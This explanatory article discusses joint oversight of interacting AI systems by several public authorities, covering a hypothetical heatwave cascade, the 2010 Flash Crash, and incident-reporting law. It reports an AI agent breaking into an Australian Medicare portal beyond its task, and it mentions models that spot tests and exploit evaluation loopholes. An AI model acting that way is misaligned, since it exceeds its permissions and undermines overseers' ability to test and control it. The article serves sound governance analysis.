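# Joint oversight of AI systems across public authorities: shared awareness and emergency coordination

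## Split mandates and AI systems that affect one another

In joint oversight of AI systems, several public authorities together supervise AI systems that affect one another. It is needed because governments divide supervision among authorities, each of which oversees the AI systems within its mandate, meaning the matters and powers the law gives it. For example, an energy regulator examines the software that balances an electricity grid, while a health authority examines the software that dispatches ambulances. If the grid software disrupts the ambulance software, the harm crosses both mandates, and it may be that neither authority can see all of it or has the power to stop it.

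A joint oversight body is any standing or temporary arrangement through which several authorities share oversight. Some are committees that meet on a schedule. A coordination cell is a smaller working group of officials from several authorities that starts work in an emergency and stands down afterwards. Few joint bodies made for AI have a track record, and much of what can be said about them comes from older fields such as financial markets, cyber security and civil emergencies.

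### How mandates come to be split

Legislatures tend to create authorities one problem at a time. The most familiar division is by sector, with one body for energy, another for transport and another for health, each with its own statute and specialists. Other laws divide the work by type of harm, so that a data protection authority pursues misuse of personal data, and a competition authority price-fixing, in any sector. Responsibilities are also divided by level of government. For example, a national regulator may oversee the grid while a city runs the traffic lights and a region runs the ambulances.

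One AI system can fall under several authorities at once. Software that schedules electric bus charging affects when the buses draw power, which concerns the energy regulator. It also affects the city's bus timetable, and if it uses passenger records, it concerns the data protection authority.

Dividing oversight between authorities lets staff specialise in one field, which improves their judgement in it, and lets the public tell whom to hold responsible. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) points out that public bodies owe much of their legitimacy to responsibility being attributed correctly. It also cites an explanation from organisational sociology, that public bodies sometimes copy the structure of similar bodies without asking whether it suits them.

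### The heatwave example

In a hypothetical case, air conditioning has pushed a city's electricity demand close to what the network can carry on the fourth day of a heatwave. A grid-balancing AI overseen by an energy regulator has to keep the load below a limit without cutting off hospitals or water pumps, so it cuts power to customers listed as flexible. These include the bus charging depots, where an interruption does little harm on an ordinary day.

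By the evening rush hour, part of the bus fleet has too little charge to run, and passengers switch to cars and taxis. A traffic AI under a transport authority detects queues on the main roads and reroutes vehicles through side streets, which keeps the average journey time within its target. An ambulance-dispatch AI under a health authority sends the crew with the shortest expected drive to each call, but its estimates are based on ordinary evenings, when the side streets are clear. It therefore sends crews into the congestion when the heat has also raised the number of calls.

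Each system stays within its own limits. The energy regulator finds that no protected customer lost power, and the transport authority finds average journey times on target. Only the health authority has evidence of harm, but to its staff the late ambulances look like the result of a busy evening. It has no jurisdiction over the traffic AI or the grid AI, and it may not know that the depots lost power. The cheapest remedy was probably to keep the depots supplied in the afternoon, but that was a matter for the energy regulator, the authority least involved with patients.

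Careful testing of each system would not necessarily have helped, because each test would hold constant something that another system changes on the day. Testers of the grid AI would treat an interrupted depot as a minor inconvenience, testers of the traffic AI would assume normal bus service, and testers of the dispatch AI would assume normal traffic.

Let x, y and z stand for the actions of the three systems. Separate checks establish that x is within the limits for grid actions, y within the limits for traffic and z within the limits for dispatch. But the delay to a patient, h(x, y, z), depends on all three, and the checks do not rule out a permitted combination that makes h dangerously large. The authorities cannot simply test every combination, because the number grows too quickly as systems are added. If each system had only ten possible settings, three systems would have 1,000 combinations,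 and ten systems would have ten billion.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that even individual general-purpose models had become harder to test reliably for safety before release, because they more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This finding applies to the heatwave example only if such models run the city's systems.

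### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is a real precedent from finance. US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The trading algorithms involved were much simpler than current AI systems, but they had different owners and affected one another across markets overseen by two regulators. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversaw futures, including the E-Mini, a contract on the S&P 500 share index. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversaw shares, including SPY, a fund that tracks the same index and trades like a share. The staffs of both agencies later wrote a joint report, and the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces its minute-by-minute summary.

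The day had begun with bad news about the European debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%, and waiting buy orders in the E-Mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already held. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

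High-frequency traders probably bought the first batches. These firms seldom hold more than three or four thousand contracts, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of the roughly 3,300 they had accumulated. In total, they traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those few minutes, and the fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, then spread the fall from futures to shares by buying the cheap E-Mini contracts and selling SPY or individual stocks. In the four and a half minutes to 2:45:27, the E-Mini fell more than 5% and SPY more than 6%.

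One second later an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the futures price began to rise. Many individual shares kept falling, however, because many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell them had stopped trading. Their programs were built to pause automatically after a sudden price move so that staff could check for faulty data. The pauses protected each firm, but with so many firms out of the market at once, sell orders for some shares met only placeholder quotes and went through at a penny. Other trades went through at $100,000. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60% away from their level at 2:40. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, later agreed to cancel those trades.

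In *The Telltale Trade*, the trade journalist Rob Daly attributed the crash to one badly timed order from a trader who did not know the depth of the market, rather than to a failure of the whole system. He added that anyone could have done the same. A different setting might well have prevented the crash. The same fund group had earlier run a sell program at least as large without a crash. That program's settings did take account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. Still, the order alone does not explain why shares traded at a penny after futures had begun to recover. Explaining that also requires the arbitrage and the simultaneous pauses, neither of which the fund controlled. The two staffs concluded that interaction between execution programs and trading algorithms "can quickly erode liquidity and result in disorderly markets" (quoted in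 Benzinga's *SEC Report*).

The regulators' review took months. On the day of the crash, the SEC (2010) published a joint statement with the CFTC promising a review of the "unusual trading activity". A preliminary report followed twelve days later, according to the SEC (2010). The full findings are dated 30 September 2010, almost five months after the crash, and an advisory committee's recommendations followed on 18 February 2011, according to the list in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The reforms under discussion included a consolidated audit trail, a single record of orders across markets.

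An investigation ought to take longer than an emergency, so the five months are not a failing in themselves. But the agencies already knew about the gap between them. In October 2009 they had published a report on the differences between their regimes, with 20 recommendations, including a joint advisory committee (vLex's *SEC And CFTC Issue Joint Report On Regulatory Harmonization* summarises it). The two chairs announced the committee's formation only in the week after the crash, and its first task was to review the crash, according to the news release in beSpacific's *SEC, CFTC Announce Creation Of Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee*. The CFTC describes the committee as inactive since 2014. On the day of the crash, one exchange's software imposed the five-second pause, and the market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall, did not trigger.

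### What research on interacting AI has found

The evidence on AI systems themselves is thinner, and much of it consists of scenarios and laboratory experiments. The broadest attempt to organise it is *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin. The paper reviews existing studies and then works through two scenarios, one about a smart electricity grid and one about social welfare, to find emergent risks. These are harms that arise from the interaction of systems and cannot be deduced from the behaviour of one system alone. The paper identifies 17 risks in seven categories.

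| Category | What goes wrong | Risks in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | The pattern of interaction keeps systems from their goals | Inadequate communication; observation sensitivity; uncontrollable communication |
| Start-up | Early errors persist | Initial signal propagation |
| Limit | Systems settle over time into a harmful pattern | Collective quality deterioration; strong coupling; herding; strategic misalignment |
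| Exit | Participants leave and the whole stops working | Emergent distrust |
| Coalition-building | Some systems form groups against the common interest | Echo chambers; power imbalance; tacit collusion |
| Resource management | Systems overuse or unfairly divide a shared resource | Mismanagement of shared resources; discriminatory resource allocation |
| Complexification | Simple risks combine into larger ones | Unpredictable evolution; lack of system-level safety; chaotic negative behaviour |

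The risk closest to the heatwave example is "lack of system-level safety", in which individually safe systems produce unsafe behaviour together. Darius and colleagues cite experiments by Erisken and co-workers, in which the behaviour of a group of language models did not follow from any simple combination of the models' individual results. They also cite the computer scientist John Rushby, who distinguished two ways in which safe components can make an unsafe whole. The first is an interaction that nobody anticipated, as when a power cut at a bus depot ends up slowing an ambulance. The second is a known connection that carries something unexpected. The heatwave example is of the second kind, because dispatchers know that traffic delays ambulances but are surprised by where the traffic goes. A map of connections between systems therefore helps authorities with unforeseen links, but much less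 with known links that behave unexpectedly.

The smart-grid scenario assumes that AI agents, programs that act with some independence towards a goal, operate at every level of the electricity system, from household appliances to cross-border power lines. Trading agents can herd. An optimistic forecast for renewable energy leads some to buy, which raises the price. Other agents buy because the price is rising, and trade media reports of the trend attract still more buyers. Pricing agents can also drift into tacit collusion. One raises its price, a competitor's agent learns that it earns more by following, and prices stay high without any agreement between the firms. Ofgem, the UK energy regulator, has warned of this in energy markets, although price-fixing is traditionally a matter for competition authorities. In one simulation of electric-car charging providers, Paudel and Das measured tacit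 collusion at between 0.14 and 0.45 on their own index, which Darius and colleagues call moderate.

The scenario's longest chain of events begins with agents that develop their own signals to coordinate. Because the signals suit machines and not people, grid staff can no longer tell normal messages from abnormal ones. A small fault, or an attacker who has learned the signals, can then break the coordination and cause a blackout. The last step has a precedent that did not involve AI. In Italy in 2003, a failure in the electricity grid spread to the communication network that the grid depended on, which made the blackout worse.

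The welfare scenario unfolds far more slowly. One agency's AI wrongly marks a citizen as high-risk, and the mark spreads to other agencies through shared databases. Their systems use similar data and scoring rules, so they also mark the citizen as high-risk. People marked this way then receive less support and begin to avoid the authorities, which the systems can treat as a sign of lower need or as new grounds for suspicion. Darius and colleagues based the scenario on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that the authorities used only in poor neighbourhoods. They know of no welfare service that runs interacting agents of this kind yet. Their analysis also suggests a risk for joint oversight, because three authorities that report the same alarm from the same database may be counting one error three times.

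The scenarios show that certain chains of events are plausible, but not how often they occur. Some of the experiments behind the taxonomy are also dated. In one, by Piatti and co-workers, AI agents had to share a limited resource without exhausting it. Even the best of 15 models sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs, but those models are now more than two years old. Darius and colleagues did not study prevention, so their work can help an authority list what to look for but offers little on what to do about it.

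### Siloed units and one-off approvals

AI systems that interact continuously need continuous oversight, but public bodies seldom organise it that way. Schmitz and colleagues interviewed six German officials in AI-related roles to find out whether existing oversight could cope with AI agents that use tools and databases across departments. Each official came from a different agency, of which three were federal, two state and one municipal.

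The officials described separate units for data protection, cyber security and accessibility, often with the power to veto a project. Project teams consulted these units at specific points, such as when they started a project or added a new kind of data or a new feature. Once a unit had given its approval, the organisations did not generally treat oversight as a continuing process. Relations between the teams and the units were often adversarial, and some interviewees admitted to trimming their projects before the units saw them. Only one interviewee could name a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI in particular.

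A one-off approval is poorly suited to AI systems that change one another's operating conditions. The grid AI in the heatwave example might have been approved when the city still ran diesel buses. If the bus company then bought electric vehicles, that approval would be out of date even though the grid AI had not changed, and the purchase would not normally prompt the grid operator's project team to return to its compliance unit.

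The study included only six interviews, and the participants came from a course on AI in the public sector that its first author coordinated, so they probably knew more about AI than the average official. The study also looked at units inside organisations. Regulators with separate statutes are less closely connected, so it seems reasonable to expect coordination between them to be harder still, though the interviews do not test this. More encouragingly, officials who had worked in steering teams that brought project staff and oversight experts together reported more successful projects and smoother oversight. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that oversight of agents needs central coordination, with much of the daily work spread among the departments that use the agents.

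### Seeing together and acting in time

Joint oversight has to solve two problems, and the older of them in the research literature is how people come to know what is going on around them. The engineer Mica Endsley gave the standard account in 1995. Endsley, in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, treated situational awareness as a basis for decisions in fast-changing settings, and named attention and working memory as critical limits on it. The model has three levels, which IEEE's *Situational Awareness* illustrates with pilots and plant operators:

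- Perception is noticing the relevant facts, as when a pilot reads altitude and heading.
- Comprehension is combining those facts into an understanding of what is happening.
- Projection is working out what will happen next if nobody acts.

In the heatwave example, the authorities collectively have perception, since each holds part of the facts. They lack comprehension because nobody puts the parts together. Projection would require someone to predict in the afternoon, while the depots have no power, that ambulances will run late by evening.

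Endsley's model describes the mind of an individual operator, but a group of authorities faces obstacles that an individual does not. Officials may lack an information gateway, a legal provision that lets one authority pass protected information to another. They may also use the same word for different things. They need shared situational awareness, which means enough common understanding for their separate actions to fit together, though they do not all have to know everything. A common operating picture, which is a shared display or report of known facts, can help, but on its own it mostly helps with perception. Three officials can look at the same map of power cuts and road closures and still miss the connection to ambulances.

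The other problem is acting in time. A joint response depends on a response chain in which someone has to detect the incident, notify the other authorities, share the facts, convene the right people, decide and act. Governance tempo is how fast authorities can notice, decide and act compared with the speed of the incident. If the chain takes three hours and the harm arrives in two, a correct decision comes too late. The tempo that authorities need varies enormously. In the Flash Crash, the steepest fall took four and a half minutes, which was too short for any meeting. Only a pre-agreed power could have helped, meaning authority, granted before the incident, to take a defined action under defined conditions. In the heatwave example, authorities have perhaps two or three hours. In the welfare scenario they could have months, and almost all the difficulty is in noticing that anything is wrong.

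The two problems also conflict, because authorities lose time if they wait for a full picture but may do damage if they act on a partial one. The firms that withdrew from the share market on 6 May 2010 faced the same choice on a smaller scale. They could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. By withdrawing to find out, they helped drive some prices down to a penny.

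## Getting the first report to every authority concerned

The response chain depends on a report, and reporting can fail at several points before any joint body hears of the incident. Someone has to notice the incident, decide that it is worth reporting and send the report. The recipient then has to read it, recognise what it is about and pass it on to the other authorities concerned. A real incident tested these steps in 2026, when an AI agent belonging to the US company OpenAI broke into an Australian government data portal.

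### The Medicare portal case

Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, runs a web portal for Medicare statistics. Early on Friday 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had just tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

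Most of what is known about the reporting comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled them in parliament on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline, which gives the following dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
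|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox | 84 |
| 14 September | Staff start checking whether the vulnerability is real | 87 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm it | 88 |
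| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and the AI Safety Institute have all heard | 92 |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days. For the first 54 or so, the company apparently did not know what its agent had done. It found the incident in a retrospective review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because the security team had the incident on record by then. That gap may have been longer, since the record existed by 12 August but could have been made earlier. In September, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. Checking this presumably took time, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the findings later.

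Where OpenAI sent the report also mattered. It was reporting an intrusion by its own agent, but it described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and wrote to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for cyber security tip-offs from the public, much as an outside researcher would have done after noticing a weakness in the portal. Services Australia was not the only agency with an interest in the intrusion. According to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the agent also accessed three other systems in June.

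OpenAI has accepted much of the criticism. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, the company apologised and wrote that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologised to members of a parliamentary committee on AI, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The company also conceded that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

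The government's own delay was nine days. Services Australia has a cyber security operations centre that works around the clock, so someone could have read the email when it arrived at 2.42 in the morning. But the agency checked that inbox only once a day, and the email sat unread for about 35 hours. Staff checked the inbox on a Friday afternoon and began triage, but they did not start to validate the report until Monday. That day the agency's chief information security officer first warned its other technology executives, and analysts worked on the case overnight.

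It was reasonable for the staff to check the tip before alerting the Prime Minister's office, because an inbox open to the public probably attracts many false alarms. Checking explains the delay up to 15 September, but not the four days after they had confirmed the vulnerability. Some recipients also needed less certainty than others. The staff could have sent the AI Safety Institute a report marked as unconfirmed with little trouble to anyone, and the Institute's own staff might have recognised sooner that this was more than a software flaw.

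The delays seem to have done little damage in this case. OpenAI found no sign of lasting access, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor. But the portal's weakness went unreported for almost three months, and anyone else who found it could have used it. Nine days would also have been far too long if the agent had still been active.

### The government's rapid review

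The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a review of what had gone wrong. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, released on 24 September, lists four partners: the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (the national signals intelligence and cyber security agency), the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. Bot Mutiny adds the government's Office of AI. On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but withheld the full report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). PM&C has since published a version of the report.

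There has been some confusion between two taskforces. Information Age describes a government taskforce that followed the incident. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) describes one that OpenAI was setting up in Australia. The reviewers recommend that the government engage with OpenAI's taskforce. The official findings come from the review.

PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judges both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but calls the company's later engagement constructive. It considers the government's incident processes well designed and well tested for malicious cyber activity, but not designed to identify and respond to a novel incident of this kind. Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so the wider policy and regulatory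 questions did not reach the rest of government early on. The review calls for faster information sharing between the technical agencies, the coordinator and others with a stake.

That diagnosis fits the timeline. The cyber security staff at Services Australia received what looked like a vulnerability report and handled it as one, checking the flaw and starting to fix it. They were much slower to pass on the news that an AI agent had broken into a government system without instructions to do so. Who reads a first report depends largely on how it is labelled. With a form that included the question "Did an AI system cause this?", the same email might have reached the AI Safety Institute on the first day.

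The review is weaker evidence because two of its contributors, Services Australia and the coordinator, were part of the chain under review. An earlier, more independent audit by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) was harsher. It rated Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents "partly effective" and found the agency poorly placed to keep services running after a major breach, according to Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. The agency agreed to ten recommendations. The same audit recorded that 82% of the central government entities surveyed reported having an incident response plan, though having a plan does not guarantee that anyone reads a particular inbox promptly.

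### Reporting duties and their deadlines

The reviewers also recommended that the government consider mandatory AI safety reporting with fixed deadlines. Albanese's government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, with a new regulator that could penalise companies that fail to report cyber security incidents to it rapidly. Other jurisdictions already have reporting duties or will soon, and the table compares six of these duties. The EU's AI Act, its code of practice, and the Californian and New York laws are specific to AI. NIS2, the EU's main cyber security directive, and CIRCIA, the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, cover cyber incidents whether or not AI is involved.

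| Duty, and who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | 15 days after awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
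| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI: signatories with the most capable models | Serious incident involving the model | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cyber security breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Code voluntary; the AI Act's underlying duty to report without undue delay has applied since August 2025 |
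| NIS2, Article 23: essential and important organisations in listed sectors | Significant incident affecting their services | National cyber incident team or competent authority | Early warning in 24 hours; fuller notification in 72 hours; final report a month later | In force through national laws, which many member states passed late |
| California's SB 53: developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident, such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
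| New York's RAISE Act: large developers of frontier models | Safety incident as the act defines it | New state office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US CIRCIA rule: critical infrastructure organisations that the rule covers | Substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 72 hours after reasonable belief; 24 hours after a payment | Binding only once CISA's final rule takes effect |

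The CIRCIA rule has taken a long time. In late September 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the agency was expected to move forward soon but that key details were still uncertain.

The deadlines differ in both length and starting point. Most start when the company becomes aware of the incident or reasonably believes that it has happened. Suppose a 72-hour duty had applied to OpenAI and the company became aware on 12 August. Its report would have been due on 15 August, 26 days before the actual email. A 15-day duty would have brought the report forward by 14 days. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, when nobody had noticed the incident. If the deadline depends on awareness, a company can even benefit from not looking very hard, unless the law also requires it to monitor its agents.

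What triggers a report matters at least as much as the deadline. An internal research agent is unlikely to count as a high-risk system on the EU market, so Article 73 would probably not have covered the Medicare breach. SB 53 would probably not have applied either, since the breach killed and injured nobody. Its definition does, however, include some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The EU code comes closer because it covers serious cyber security breaches, but lawyers could argue about whether this one was serious enough. NIS2 and CIRCIA require the organisation that suffers an incident to report it. Under similar rules, Services Australia would have had to report the breach, but it did not know about it until OpenAI wrote.

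The heatwave example shows how Article 73 would work if its postponed duties already applied. All three systems would probably be high-risk, because the act's list includes safety components for electricity supply and road traffic, and systems that dispatch emergency services. If a patient dies after an ambulance arrives late, the provider of the dispatch AI may have to report the death. The act also covers harm that a system causes indirectly, so in principle the provider of the grid AI may have to report it too. But that provider's duty depends on a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the death, and it has little reason to look for patients harmed by an interruption at a bus depot. The most likely result is that only the dispatch provider reports, and its report goes to the authority least able to act on the electricity supply.

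The report could also arrive up to ten days later, when the heatwave is over. Even NIS2's 24-hour deadline is too slow for an emergency that develops in two or three hours. Statutory reports help authorities investigate and notice patterns, but a coordination cell needs faster warning than these laws guarantee, such as a phone call between duty officers.

Most of these laws contain rules for passing reports on, but their reach varies. Under Article 73, national authorities must notify the European Commission of serious incidents immediately, and must inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights when those rights are at stake. California's Office of Emergency Services may send reports to other state agencies or to the federal government, but does not have to. CIRCIA, by contrast, requires federal agencies to pass any cyber incident report they receive to CISA within 24 hours. NIS2 usefully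 requires the recipient of an early warning to answer the sender within 24 hours, where possible, so a sender who hears nothing by then has reason to telephone. Services Australia's staff had still not opened OpenAI's email 24 hours after it was sent.

### The October 2026 US guidance

In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA tried to define what an AI developer should report. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The Medicare breach took place in this setting. The title and definitions use "Super Intelligence", or SI, the US administration's official name for AI since September 2026.

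The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures for keeping an agent within its task or under human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so it does not count as a control incident if an agent follows instructions that a criminal hid in a web page. The actions need not affect anybody outside the company. A "near-miss" is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

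The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cyber security incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An event can be both, as the Medicare breach appears to have been, with OpenAI's agent as the source and the portal as the target. The email described the target, and the agency that received it responded accordingly. Other control incidents, such as an agent making unauthorised payments or moving physical machinery without permission, are not cyber security incidents, so a cyber security authority would have no obvious reason to receive reports of them.

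On reporting, the guidance advises developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. In the Medicare case, a developer following this advice would have written to Services Australia and notified government separately, without relying on Services Australia to tell everyone else. The agencies also advise developers to set up their own channels for outsiders to report incidents to them, which covers cases where the victim notices before the developer does.

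The guidance is a limited basis for joint oversight because it is voluntary and its definitions leave room for disagreement. In its press release, NSA (2026) described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The definition in the guidance is broader and includes incidents that never leave the developer's systems. A company that relied on the press release might not report an agent that had disabled an internal safeguard. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now each developer largely decides what counts as significant.

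The US definitions can also miss harm from interactions between AI systems, as the heatwave example shows. All three systems do what their operators set them to do, so none of them takes an uninstructed action or gets around a control. Under the definitions, there has been no control incident and probably no near-miss, even though patients have waited too long for ambulances. The definitions suit a single agent that oversteps its bounds, so authorities worried about interactions would need a further trigger, such as an unexplained failure of a public service that depends on another operator's AI.

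### The case for a single reporting point

Because there are so many recipients and deadlines, an obvious proposal is for companies to send one report to a single body, which forwards it to every authority concerned. Australian businesses already often have to report one cyber incident to several regulators, depending on their sector and how serious the consequences are. During an emergency, the staff who write these reports are often the same people needed to fix the problem.

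A single reporting point also means the sender doesn't have to decide which authorities to notify, which it may be badly placed to do. OpenAI's staff in the United States could hardly be expected to know which Australian agencies should hear about an AI agent in a health statistics portal. The people who run a national reporting point could keep a list of the agencies to notify. They would also see reports side by side, which would help them spot connections. In the United States, CISA recently changed its incident form to help identify attacks that might be linked. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the changes also cut duplicate questions and help analysts decide which reports to read first.

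The EU has gone furthest towards this model, but its general version is still only a proposal. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point, run by the EU cyber security agency ENISA, for reports under NIS2, the data protection regulation and several other laws. This proposal is separate from the July 2026 amendment that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The entry point would not accept reports under Article 73 of the AI Act, so a company whose AI system caused a cyber incident might still have to report twice.

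The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already requires a narrower version of this. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents through one platform, which sends each notification to a national cyber incident team and ENISA at the same time. The national team then passes it to its counterparts in other affected countries. The platform is too new to have much of a record, and it serves cyber security bodies that already work together. Forwarding reports between energy, transport and health authorities would be harder.

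Critics of single reporting points worry first about depending on one channel, because if the point is offline or its staff misread a report, every authority stays uninformed. A central store of unrepaired vulnerabilities is also an attractive target for attackers. The Medicare case partly supports the first objection, since OpenAI's report depended on a single inbox that nobody was watching. But the fault lay in how Services Australia ran the inbox, which can be fixed fairly cheaply. The reporting point could send each reporter a receipt from a named officer within an hour, and publish a telephone number to use if no receipt comes. It could also forward reports automatically on arrival, before anyone has validated them. With automatic forwarding, the AI Safety Institute would have had OpenAI's email on 10 September, provided that the form had marked it as an AI incident.

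A second objection to automatic forwarding is that authorities may receive more reports than they can read. Companies that face penalties for not reporting tend to report anything doubtful, and near-misses could easily outnumber incidents. Suppose a reporting point receives 50 reports a day and forwards them all to six authorities. If each report takes ten minutes to read, each authority spends more than eight hours a day reading, mostly about matters outside its mandate. An important report could then go unread at all six authorities.

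It seems better to sort reports than to reduce their number, since the early signs of an interaction between systems may look trivial to whoever reports them. The contact point could use a severity scale to send urgent reports to a duty officer in every authority on the list and collect the rest in a daily digest. Sorting also requires people who understand the systems, and governments are short of them. In a report on US preparedness, the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) judged the existing arrangements insufficient, partly because expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies.

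The hardest objection is that a company may tell one trusted agency about an embarrassing failure, but hold back if it expects the report to reach a regulator that can fine it. Australian lawmakers faced this problem with cyber incidents. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25* describes a "limited use" obligation, since enacted, which restricts how the National Cyber Security Coordinator may share what companies disclose. It is meant to give businesses the confidence to come forward. The rapid reviewers want the government to explore similar protections for AI developers and others who report incidents and near-misses.

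But a law that stops the coordinator from telling the energy regulator about a report works against the purpose of a single reporting point, which is to share reports. The law could instead limit how the regulator uses the report. If the regulator could read it and act to protect the public, but not use it as evidence for a fine, the company would keep most of its incentive to report. The company would still face some risk, because wider circulation makes leaks more likely, and a regulator who knows where to look can often find the same evidence by other means.

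The reporting point could also split each report in two. A short notice giving the time, place, type of system and public services affected would go to everyone on the list. The technical details, including any vulnerability that is still open, would go only to the authorities that need them and have an information gateway. An authority that received only the short notice would at least know whom to ask. The Cyber Resilience Act has a related safeguard that allows the national team that first receives a notification to delay forwarding it in exceptional cases, on justified security grounds.

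On balance, a single reporting point seems worthwhile, provided that it forwards short notices automatically, confirms receipt and leaves a second channel open. The evidence is still indirect. The Medicare case shows how a report can stall when forwarding depends on one agency's judgement, but no country has yet shown that a joint reporting point for AI incidents works better.

However, a single reporting point can only forward what somebody sends it. On the afternoon of the heatwave, the grid operator has no incident to report, because its system is supposed to cut power to flexible customers. The health authority will not be notified about the bus depots by any reporting point unless the authorities have also agreed to share information about the grid operator's routine actions.

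## Building a shared picture from separately held information

The health authority can learn about the bus depots from a common operating picture if the picture includes ordinary operating information as well as alarms. But that information belongs to several operators and authorities, which often have legal or commercial reasons not to share it.

### What the picture has to hold

The shared picture of a flood or fire is usually a map, but a table is more useful for connected AI systems. It starts with a register of who runs each system, which authority oversees it and who answers the phone at night. *Transforming in Contact* (Samuel, 2026) proposes a central registry of the AI models that US agencies use, with their version numbers. The EU's AI Act will require providers to register high-risk systems once its postponed duties apply, but the heatwave systems would be split between registers.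 The dispatch AI would go into an EU database and the other two into national registers, because the act treats critical infrastructure separately.

A register lists systems one at a time, so the authorities also need a map of which systems affect which others. A map of data connections alone would show the three systems as unconnected, because the grid AI sends no data to the traffic AI, but they are connected through buses and roads. The people who know about this connection work for the bus company, which runs none of the three systems, so the map has to include some organisations that no AI regulator oversees.

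The logs need a common clock. Suppose the traffic log uses summer time and the ambulance log uses standard time, which is an hour behind. The traffic AI starts rerouting at 4.50 p.m. and the first crew arrives late at 5.10, but the ambulance log records the arrival at 4.10. Anyone comparing the raw logs would conclude that the delay came first and that the rerouting could not have caused it.

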